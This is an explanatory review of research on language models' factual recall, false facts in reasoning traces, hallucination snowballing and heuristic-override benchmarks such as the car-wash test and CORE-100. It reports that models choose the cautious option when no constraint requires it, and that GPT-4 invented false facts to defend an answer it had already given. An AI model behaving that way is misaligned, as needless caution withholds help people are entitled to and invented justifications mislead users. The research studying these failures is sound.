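Hu and colleagues also wrote 1,500 questions of the same kind, 500 each about athletes, musicians and buildings. GPT-5.2 got 7.2% of the athlete questions wrong, 9.6% of the musician questions and 17.4% of the building questions. The probes showed that it had the necessary knowledge for 425 questions in each group. It made 87 errors on buildings. Even if it missed all 75 questions where it lacked the knowledge, at least 12 of its errors were about facts it knew, so the problem is evidently not limited to questions about scientists.

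### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

Scientist QA starts from facts that a model can confirm when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues studied an earlier stage, whether a model can produce a fact it stores. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each.

Two of the ten questions test storage. With reasoning off, the model gets the passage that leads up to the fact in the original article and has to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. One passage is about the Scottish band Love and Money and stops just before the name of its bassist, Bobby Paterson. Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two ask for the band's bassist, and two name the bassist and ask for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

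Calderon and colleagues collected eight answers to each question from 13 models, with and without reasoning, for a total of about 4.5 million answers. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. They counted a fact as stored if the model passed at least one of the two storage questions, and as known if it passed all four recall questions.

| Model | Not stored | Stored but not recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled without reasoning |
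|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

(In the remaining 1% or less, a model answered correctly with reasoning although it had failed the storage test.)

The smallest model lacks most of the facts, but the largest models store nearly all of them, including most of the ones they fail to recall. GPT-5.2 had stored 72% of the facts it couldn't recall even with reasoning.

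The definitions exaggerate this gap somewhat. A model needs to pass only one of two questions to count as storing a fact, but all four to count as knowing it. A model that passes any single question with probability 0.9, independently of the others, would appear to store 99% of the facts ($1 - 0.1^2$) and to know only 66% ($0.9^4$), even though storage and recall would be equally reliable. Real failures aren't independent, so the true effect is smaller.

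Other results are harder to attribute to the scoring. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. The storage test is so easy that scores bunch near 100%, which hides some of the difference in storage, but the 21-point drop in recall is still large.

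The reverse questions are the most relevant to Scientist QA. Without reasoning, GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had stored and the reverse questions for 74%. In multiple choice, the reverse questions were no harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. So models can recognise an answer that they fail to produce. The Scientist QA probes also test recognition, since each one includes the scientist and the prize and requires only a yes or no. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model would recall the fact unprompted.

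Still, a known-fact error isn't simply a failure of recall in this sense. The main question about Witten and Einstein names both men and the Nobel Prize, so the model has the same cues as in the probes, but nobody asks it whether Einstein won the prize. It has to raise that question itself while the rest of the description points elsewhere, and reasoning gives it a chance to do so. In the study of stored facts, reasoning likewise helped models built for reasoning recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20% of those they had not stored.

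A model that names James Grant, the singer in Love and Money, as the band's bassist has probably misapplied a true fact about the band, whereas a made-up name would be a guess. Calderon and colleagues graded both kinds of answer as incorrect, so their figures measure how often recall fails, but not how often a model substitutes another fact it remembers.

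## Does a false fact in the reasoning lead to a false answer?

Reasoning generally makes a model better at recalling facts, even when the question needs no intermediate steps. Gekhman and colleagues measured the benefit with pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Turning reasoning on raised pass@$k$ for all three models they tested, and nearly doubled it in some cases for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. About 90% of the questions in that set ask for a single fact, and they found no sign that reasoning helped more on the more complex questions.

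Some of the facts a model recalls while reasoning are false, however, and it takes several kinds of experiment to find out whether they make its answer wrong.

### Two ways that reasoning helps recall

One way is through extra computation. A model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it generates, so a longer trace allows more computation before the answer, whatever the words are. The "Let me think." experiment tests this with filler as long as the original trace. On EntityQuestions, the filler raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy to 55.4%, from 45.7% with reasoning off.

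The amount of filler text matters in itself, apart from any advantage the model gets from having had more training in reasoning mode. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by also running the model in that mode with the filler sentence written only once, and the model consistently did better with the long filler. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) of filler and declined from 4,096 onwards.

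One question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning off, the model answered 2019. With reasoning on, it correctly answered 2018, although in its trace it only restated the question and planned a web search that it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 when given the long filler, but not when given the single sentence.

The other way is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each trace and deleted any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. With reasoning turned off, they gave the model either the remaining facts or a control text of similar length that contained no facts. When asked about Nepal's tenth king, the model correctly answered Birendra when given the list of earlier kings, but named the seventh king when given the control text.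 The facts did considerably better than the control text on both datasets, so their benefit doesn't come only from added length.

Over many attempts, a short list of facts recovered most of the gain from reasoning. On a single attempt, the filler alone did nearly as well as real traces, which scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions with a few questions left out. Priming is still the relevant mechanism here, because if true facts about Nepal's kings can lead a model to the right king, false ones might mislead it.

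### What an audit of recalled facts found

Gekhman and colleagues compared their fact-checked traces that contained a false fact with clean traces, in which every recalled fact was correct. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the clean traces ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of the traces with a false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

These gaps could appear even if false facts did not cause wrong answers, because hard questions tend to produce both. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in 90% of its traces and a hard one in 10%, whether or not a trace contains a false fact. If 90 out of 100 traces on the easy question contain no false fact, but only 10 out of 100 on the hard one, then 82% of all traces without a false fact end correctly, compared with 18% of those with one, purely because the questions differ in difficulty.

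Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared clean and false-fact traces within each question. They kept questions with at least ten traces of each kind and dropped those that the model always or never got right. They plotted each question's success rate in false-fact traces against its success rate in clean traces and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line of slope 1. The slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If the line passes near zero, a question that the model gets right in 50% of clean traces would be right in about 42% or 43% of false-fact traces. This gap is much smaller than the one in the pooled figures, especially for EntityQuestions.

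Even this smaller gap may be partly an artefact. The success rate in clean traces is estimated from a limited sample, and random error on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line. If the true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, false facts have no effect and each question has $n$ clean traces, an ordinary regression has an expected slope of about $n/(n+2)$, which is 0.83 for ten traces and 0.96 for fifty. Noise would explain the whole result only if most questions had close to the minimum number of clean traces, but it probably explains some of it. The average difference between the two success rates would be a better measure because it doesn't have this bias.

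A real gap within questions still wouldn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because two traces on the same question can differ in many other ways. A model that confuses the person in the question with a namesake may write several false facts and then a false answer, and correcting one of the facts would leave the confusion in place. A model may also settle on a wrong answer first and then produce false facts that fit it. Longer traces have more room for false facts, and they may be longer because the model is having difficulty with the question.

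The labels are also imperfect. The researchers told the checking model to mark a fact incorrect if a search found no evidence for it, so an obscure truth could count as false. They checked ten "correct" and ten "incorrect" labels by hand and agreed with all of them, but ten out of ten for each label is compatible with an error rate of up to about a quarter. Choosing traces whose facts are all correct raises accuracy, but it could do so even if correct facts were only a sign that the reasoning was going well.

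### Putting an error into the trace

A more direct test is to change the trace and let the model continue. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, showed that inserted text can have a large effect. They asked three open-weights reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and started the trace with a reason to leave out an obvious choice, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Without the insertion, the expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists. With plausible reasons such as this, it appeared in 43.6% of DeepSeek-R1's lists and 7.1% of Qwen3-235B's.

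These lists have no correct answer, however, and the inserted text told the model what to do. When a question has a definite answer, models often reject a false fact in their reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted false mathematical statements and other disruptions into the reasoning traces of nine open-weights models. They used 600 competition problems that every model had already solved. They cut each trace at one of five points, replaced the last step before the cut and sampled eight continuations. They counted the model as having recovered if at least five of the eight were correct.

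Most models recovered almost every time a false fact was inserted into their reasoning, though the smallest did worse and early insertions did more damage. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The inserted "fact" was that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. A 14-billion-parameter model continued, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and went back to the problem. False facts lengthened the reasoning traces of seven of the nine models by 10% to 22%, and those of the other two by more.

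This result is reassuring about mathematics, but it may not carry over to recalled facts. A model can test the false statement about multiplication by trying a number: 9 × 23 is 207, while 10 less than 523 is 513. It can't calculate the right birth year after recalling the wrong one. The models under test had also already shown that they could solve the problems, and the insertions came from another model, whereas in a retrieved-knowledge error the model has to catch a falsehood that came from its own weights.

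In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted whole passages of bad reasoning, and models recovered much less well. Some passages were wrong solutions by a small model. Others were solutions to a slightly different question, such as finding the value of a polynomial at 6 instead of 8. The second kind resembles a misapplied fact, because the reasoning fits a similar question. Accuracy fell with every kind of passage they tried, by as much as 92% of its original level. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped with complete passages of these two kinds, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

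The two studies share several models, so the choice of models can't explain the difference. Von Recum and colleagues changed one step in a model's own successful reasoning, so the model could still return to the correct steps before it. Yang and colleagues gave the model an entire line of thought from elsewhere, which often included a final answer.

#### What makes a model more likely to recover

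Models seem to recover from an error more often when it is easy to see and when more correct material surrounds it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which numbers were changed in the worked solutions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. All three models recovered more often when a number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text, less often when the wrong number was the result of a new calculation, and least often when the wrong result appeared twice.

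By this pattern, a retrieved-knowledge error should be hard to recover from. The false fact fits the topic, so it is plausible in the way a number that is off by 1 is. The model recalls the fact from its weights, so the prompt usually contains no correct version to copy. Each time the model repeats the false fact, the fact appears better supported.

The clearest case of false statements doing little harm comes from chemistry. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read a description of a molecule and write out its structure. Their reasoning traces often mention functional groups, small clusters of atoms such as a carboxylic acid. In 35% of its traces on this task, a model called Chem-R mentioned at least one group that did not appear in the question, the model's answer or the correct molecule.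 These invented groups were about as common before right answers as before wrong ones.

Li and colleagues then replaced a correct functional group in the trace with a wrong one. Across models and tasks, this made between 1% and 11% of correct answers wrong. Making the same replacement in the question changed between 16% and 78% of correct answers. The models evidently took this information mainly from the question, not from their restatements of it in the trace. But some parts of the trace mattered more. Chem-R often wrote out fragments of the molecule in chemical notation, and corrupting a fragment made 11.5% of its correct answers wrong. The figure was 34.6% for a version of Chem-R trained to invent fewer functional groups.

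A false statement is therefore most likely to cause a wrong answer when the answer depends on it and the model has no better source for that information. In the chemistry task, the question often supplies the correct group, but in a closed-book question about Nepal's kings, the trace may be the only text that lists them.

#### Correcting a false claim

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, came closer to testing recalled facts. They asked about the technical documents that specify how the internet works, and some of the questions had false premises. They edited corrections into reasoning traces that had ended in false answers, then let the model continue from there. The model accepted 71.83% of the edits but reversed its false answer in only 22.5% of the cases.

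The false claims may still have mattered, because the traces contained about seven each on average, and correcting one leaves several others that can lead to the same answer. Correcting earlier claims had more effect than correcting later ones, as one would expect if later claims build on earlier ones. Lu and colleagues also inserted false claims into traces that had led to correct answers. In the examples they print, the model included one inserted claim in its final answer but dropped another and finished much as before.

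The evidence on whether doubt leads to recovery is mixed. Von Recum and colleagues found that doubt rose after each disruption and was slightly more common in traces that ended correctly. For questions without false premises, Lu and colleagues found an average of 9.33 explicit re-examinations in traces with false answers, compared with 4.40 in traces with correct ones. Some of these re-examinations reinforced the false claim. But models may also re-examine more when they lack the needed knowledge, so the counts don't show that re-examination caused the errors.

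Errors that models make on their own are harder to recover from than most single inserted ones. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of cases with at least one detected failure, compared with 17.8% for ordinary instruction-following models. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, the rates were 16.8% and 6.3%, and on the logic test LogiQA2 the reasoning models recovered less often than the instruction-following models. These results differ from the near-perfect recovery that von Recum and colleagues found, partly because their study used only problems that the models could solve, whereas a spontaneous failure is often a sign that the problem is too hard.

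### Defending a first false claim

The false fact can also come after the answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that need several steps to answer. The models almost always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified it. GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not prime and justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677, when the product is 9685. When asked separately, GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9677.

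Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, in which a model commits to an early mistake and then makes further mistakes it wouldn't otherwise make. They extracted the false claims from the justifications and asked about each one in a new session. ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. These rates may be somewhat inflated because every claim in the test was false, so a model that tended to reject claims would have scored well. Still, GPT-4 could evidently check many of the claims it had just made.

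Another of their questions asked whether any US senator had represented New Hampshire and attended the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale, but when asked directly where Hale had studied, it answered Bowdoin. The false answer came first, and the model then produced the false fact about Hale to support it. The same thing can happen inside a trace if a model picks a candidate early, which is one reason the audit of Gemini's traces can't establish whether false facts caused the false answers.

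Asking the models to think step by step removed all the errors on the senator questions and left error rates of at most 10% on prime numbers and 30% on flight connections. But about 95% of the errors GPT-4 still made involved snowballing. Reasoning first mainly prevents a hasty "yes" or "no" and does less about mistakes made partway through.

Newer models show similar behaviour. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a trace in which gpt-oss-20b, an open-weights OpenAI model, wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then invented details to support that date and expressed more confidence in it. With more reasoning, wrong answers tended to appear earlier in the trace and to recur more often.

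Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured whether false claims tend to follow one another in long answers by Qwen3 models. A claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. The pattern held when Chakrabarti used only answers that contained both true and false claims. This restriction reduces the effect of topic difficulty, although one part of an answer can still be harder than another.

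Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball faster, but they don't make more false claims overall. After a true claim, the chance of a false one fell from 0.74 in the smallest model to 0.29 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Multiplying these figures by the ratios gives the chance of a false claim after another false claim, which is about 0.80 for the smallest model and 0.50 for the larger one. The larger model is therefore more accurate in both cases, but a previous false claim raises its chance of making another by a larger proportion.

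### Do reasoning models state more falsehoods than their predecessors?

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 2025 OpenAI reported more hallucination in its reasoning model o3 than in the earlier o1, while DeepSeek reported that R1 improved on SimpleQA. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can give more correct answers and more false ones at the same time. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines the other 50. If its successor gets 28 right and 50 wrong and declines 22, both accuracy and the number of false answers have risen.

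Yao and colleagues proposed that training explains the difference. Developers can teach reasoning through worked examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards correct final answers), or the first followed by the second. The table gives accuracy before and after this training for some of the models Yao and colleagues compared. Sometimes the "before" model is closely related to the one the developers started from, but not the same.

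| Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Examples, then reinforcement | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples, then reinforcement | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement only | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement only | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Examples only | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
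| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Examples only | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

Models with both stages of training improved, and most of the others got worse on at least one test. Yao and colleagues found that models trained with the weaker methods often repeated the same flawed line of thought. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone also gave final answers that didn't match their reasoning. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of hallucination, because a model that gets stuck in a loop and never answers loses accuracy without stating a falsehood in its answer. The explanation also doesn't account for o3, unless its training differed in some relevant way from that of the models that improved.

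A simpler explanation is that reasoning makes models more likely to attempt an answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models* attributes much of the rise in hallucination with longer thinking to models attempting more answers. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning recovers many more of the facts a model has stored than of those it hasn't. Another attempt may find a stored fact, but will probably produce a guess if the fact isn't stored.

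Questions about invented subjects isolate the second case, because the model has nothing to recall. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about terms and entities that don't exist, and reasoning models hallucinated at higher rates than other models. They were more likely to hold back when asked whether the thing existed, but did much worse when a question presupposed its existence and asked for a meaning, date or place. Having the same model reason more didn't raise its hallucination rate, and gpt-oss-20b did better at medium effort than at low, so the length of the reasoning can't fully explain the difference between the two groups.

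The amount of reasoning also made little difference in tests of more recent models. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests statements about a simulated grid world, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 4.8% both with reasoning off and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 7.2% with reasoning off to 8.1% at maximum effort, mostly because it did worse on questions about cause and effect. The facts come from the grid world, though, so these rates don't measure how often the models recall something false about the real world.

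Comparing successive models such as o1 and o3 can't show whether improving a model's reasoning makes it less factually reliable, because the models also differ in their data, training and readiness to answer. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources on this supposed trade-off. None of the comparisons established that a specific change had both improved a model's reasoning and reduced its factual reliability under matched conditions.

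## When does a sound rule of thumb override the detail that decides the case?

In February 2026 a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that all four (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral) recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opper AI then put the question to 53 models, and only five gave the correct answer, to drive, across repeated trials. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks later got the same wrong answer from every GPT model with reasoning switched off, including GPT-5.5.

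Walking is good advice for almost any other errand at that distance, so the mistake is letting a sound rule override the deciding detail, rather than recalling a false one. Models also seem to know that the car has to be at the car wash. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, with the distance changed to 100 metres, and it recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 cases. That is a leading question, so the corrections show only that the model can use the fact once someone points to it. In about 70% of all the failures Jo collected, the model reasoned about distance alone. In another 20% it added reasons such as saving fuel. In the remaining 10% it mentioned that the car needed to be there but still recommended walking, and one such answer told the user to walk over and then drive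 the car through the wash bay.

### How distance and the constraint combine

Li and colleagues wanted to see how much weight the constraint carries against the distance. They used seven open-weights models, whose exact word probabilities are available, and measured each model's preference as

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}).$$

A positive score favours walking, and a score of 2.3 makes "walk" about ten times as likely as "drive". The distance ranged from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in 14 steps. The comparison case, a trip to a coffee shop, used the same range of distances, and walking there is sensible if the shop is near.

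| Model | Score at 10 m, coffee shop | Score at 10 m, car wash | Starts to favour driving, coffee shop | Starts to favour driving, car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
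| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would favour driving at every distance. Six of the seven models instead favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving at a point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, depending on the model. Every model was more inclined to drive to the car wash than to the coffee shop, so the constraint had some effect. But it lowered the score for walking by roughly the same amount at every distance (between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model), and the score still fell with distance much as it did for the coffee shop. Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint influences the decision but doesn't determine it.

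Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. However, the constraint lowered its score by just 2.5 on average, less than the 2.9 for Qwen3-32B, which answered all six wordings of the original question wrongly. GPT-OSS-120B got the answer right mainly because it already had so little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

Li and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.80 between the paired curves, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate strongly. A model that recognises the constraint could also produce a falling curve, since a long distance is one more reason to drive. The small shift in GPT-OSS-120B is better evidence that the model doesn't treat the car's presence as a requirement.

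The scores also measure immediate answers, given without written reasoning, and these aren't always sensible even when there is no constraint. For example, GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to the coffee shop when it was 100 kilometres away.

Two other scenarios gave similar results, one about filling the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away and one about replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across all three scenarios, the six failing models answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly. The tyre question is a doubtful test, though, because its expected answer is to drive, while the same paper elsewhere gives driving on a flat tyre as an example of something a person can't sensibly do.

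Models can also follow the constraint instead of the cue. In another set of prompts, the tempting option was a cheaper venue that couldn't provide the service. Five of six models chose correctly at every price difference tested, because the constraint moved their scores much further than it did in the car wash prompts. Whether a cue overrides a constraint seems to depend on how strongly the model weighs that particular constraint against that particular cue, and the car wash combines a strong cue with a weak constraint.

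### Which constraints models miss most

Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts about everyday choices, to see how widespread the problem is. In the 142 core questions, a cue such as a short distance or a low price suggests one action, but an unstated constraint requires another. They asked each of 14 models every question ten times and used another model to grade the answers. Average accuracy on the core questions was 84.2%, ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5.

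| What the constraint concerns | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of an object | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Steps and opening times | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| What a service offers | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | A person can't carry a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Preconditions | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Presence was the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91.1% of these questions correctly, GPT-5.4 60.6%, and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. GPT-OSS-120B, which did so well on the car wash test, scored only 31.7%. The two tests differ in format, but the low score fits the view that the model had no general grasp of such constraints.

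Accuracy also rose as the cue weakened, from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one. This is harder to interpret because one weak-cue prompt puts the car wash about two miles away, a distance many people would drive for any reason. A model can answer that prompt correctly by following the usual rule about distance, without considering the car.

HOB includes 141 questions rewritten to remove the constraint, such as a trip to the car wash to pick up a gift card. Average accuracy on these was 73.9%, lower than on the originals. The two models that scored worst on the originals, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, scored best on the rewrites, at about 87%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.9% on the originals but only 63.0% on the rewrites. Some models may simply favor the easy option and others the cautious one, which would help them on one set of questions and hurt them on the other.

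HOB can't establish this because its rewrites change too much of each question. The two versions differed in length by about ten words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs that Li and colleagues checked were close enough to count as the same question with one fact altered.

### Why a right answer can mislead

Suppose a model recommends driving when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Its answer may depend on the fact that the car must be there, or it may recommend driving for any question of this kind. A paired test distinguishes these possibilities by repeating the question with that constraint removed.

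| Going to wash the car | Going to buy a gift card | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Walk | The answer follows the constraint |
| Drive | Drive | Over-activation |
| Walk | Walk | Under-activation |
| Walk | Drive | Reversed |

Over-activation means applying a constraint where it doesn't hold, and under-activation means missing one that does. A model that shows either of the first two patterns would get full marks on a benchmark whose questions are only about washing the car.

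Li and colleagues combine the two versions in a measure called selectivity. If the cautious choice is the action that the constraint would require, such as driving, then

$$S = P(\text{cautious choice} \mid \text{constraint holds}) - P(\text{cautious choice} \mid \text{constraint removed}).$$

A perfect model has $S = 1 - 0 = 1$. A model that always chooses caution has $S = 1 - 1 = 0$, although it would score 100% on a benchmark of trick questions. A model that always takes the easy option also has $S = 0$ and would score 0% on that benchmark.

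If $U$ is the rate of under-activation and $O$ is the rate of over-activation, accuracy on the trick questions is $1 - U$, and average accuracy over both versions is $\frac{1}{2}[(1 - U) + (1 - O)]$. The first minus the second is $\frac{1}{2}(O - U)$, so testing on trick questions alone overstates a model's average accuracy when it over-activates more often than it under-activates.

### One hundred pairs

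Li and colleagues then built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differ by a minimal edit. In one pair, the word "couch" becomes "lamp", which a person can carry. The two versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average.

Five annotators from a trained pool of 22 judged each version of each scenario. A scenario could be included only if at least four of the five agreed on the action for each version and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 24 were excluded for recorded reasons and another 17 failed the last round. One rejected question assumed that a jewellery shop wouldn't replace a watch battery, but many do. The rejects apparently include HOB's own car-wash scenario, whose identifier is listed among those that failed validation even after a rewrite. Everyday constraints are evidently harder to define than they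 appear in the original question.

In July 2026 the researchers ran ten models on the set. Each model answered every prompt seven times, choosing between two labelled options.

| | Cautious when the constraint holds | Cautious when it is removed | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
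| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

(The last column comes from unrounded figures.)

Claude Opus 4.6 made the cautious choice every time a constraint required it, so it would have scored 100% on a benchmark of only trick questions. But it also made that choice in 18% of its answers when no constraint required it. Its selectivity, the difference between these two rates, is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. GPT-5.4's selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. GPT-5.4 was right in 91.6% of its answers when the constraint held and 69.4% when it didn't, an average of 80.5%, so its accuracy on the trick questions alone overstates its average accuracy by 11 points.

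All ten models over-activated more often than they under-activated, so trick questions alone would overstate their performance. Pairing also changes the ranking, moving Claude Opus 4.6 from first to fourth and DeepSeek R1 from fifth to second. However, the order of the top five models is not firm because their uncertainty ranges overlap.

The human score of 0.867 is probably higher than a new group of people would achieve. An item was included only if at least four of the five raters agreed on both versions, which guarantees those raters a selectivity of at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The gap between people and the best models may therefore be small or absent, but the gap for GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout is much larger.

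Models again missed constraints most often when an object had to be present. Across all ten models, 73% of answers in these cases were the cautious choice, compared with 92% or more for every other type of constraint. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of these answers. In one scenario, the user wants new tyres put on a car at a shop across the street, and models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such errors. These figures come from just 16 scenarios, but they are consistent with HOB. Over-activation was about equally common for all constraint types, at 19% to 28%.

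Li and colleagues also added a clause that states the constraint, for example that the couch is too heavy to carry. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%, while an irrelevant clause of the same length, about the colour of the couch, made almost no difference. The added clause, like the scientists' profiles in Scientist QA, gives the model a fact it would otherwise have to supply itself.

The causes of over-activation are less clear. It could be another form of override, in which a model recalls that furniture is heavy and the word "lamp" doesn't outweigh that rule. A model could also prefer whichever option looks safer, which wouldn't involve recalled knowledge. Some models may have learned from the viral question, which had circulated for five months before the test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this exposure could raise accuracy when the constraint holds.

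The same mistake can affect grading. GPT-5.4 graded 480 answers already known to be right or wrong. When the grading instructions described the constraint from the original version of each scenario, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-removed versions as wrong. Without that description, it graded all 480 correctly. A badly instructed grader could therefore make a model look over-cautious when it isn't.

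### What earlier benchmarks can still show

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 questions in 20 categories, but did not pair the questions with versions that remove the constraint. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. The category closest to the car wash question, called implicit physical constraint, was one of the two hardest, averaging 40.0%. One of its questions asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street.

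The failures are still good evidence, because a model that recommends walking to return a rental car has missed the constraint, however it would answer about another errand. The successes and the comparisons between models are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o, which Tang takes as a sign of substantially better reasoning. Some of that gain could come from greater caution, and GPT-5.4 was one of the most over-cautious models on CORE-100. This objection applies only to questions where the cautious answer happens to be right, so it doesn't affect *BrainBench*'s categories on counting or exponential growth.

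*BrainBench* also lacks a formal human baseline, and some of its answers are debatable. For one question, the answer marked correct is to sail a boat that needs repair to a dock 100 metres away, but the boat may not be fit to sail.

Tang also reports how often models were right in every run, which was 74.0% for the best model. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its total of 300 responses for 100 questions implies three. The category results also point to three, because a change of 26.7 points is possible with 15 responses per category but not with 50. Being right in all three runs is easier than being right in all ten, so the models may be less consistent than the figures suggest.

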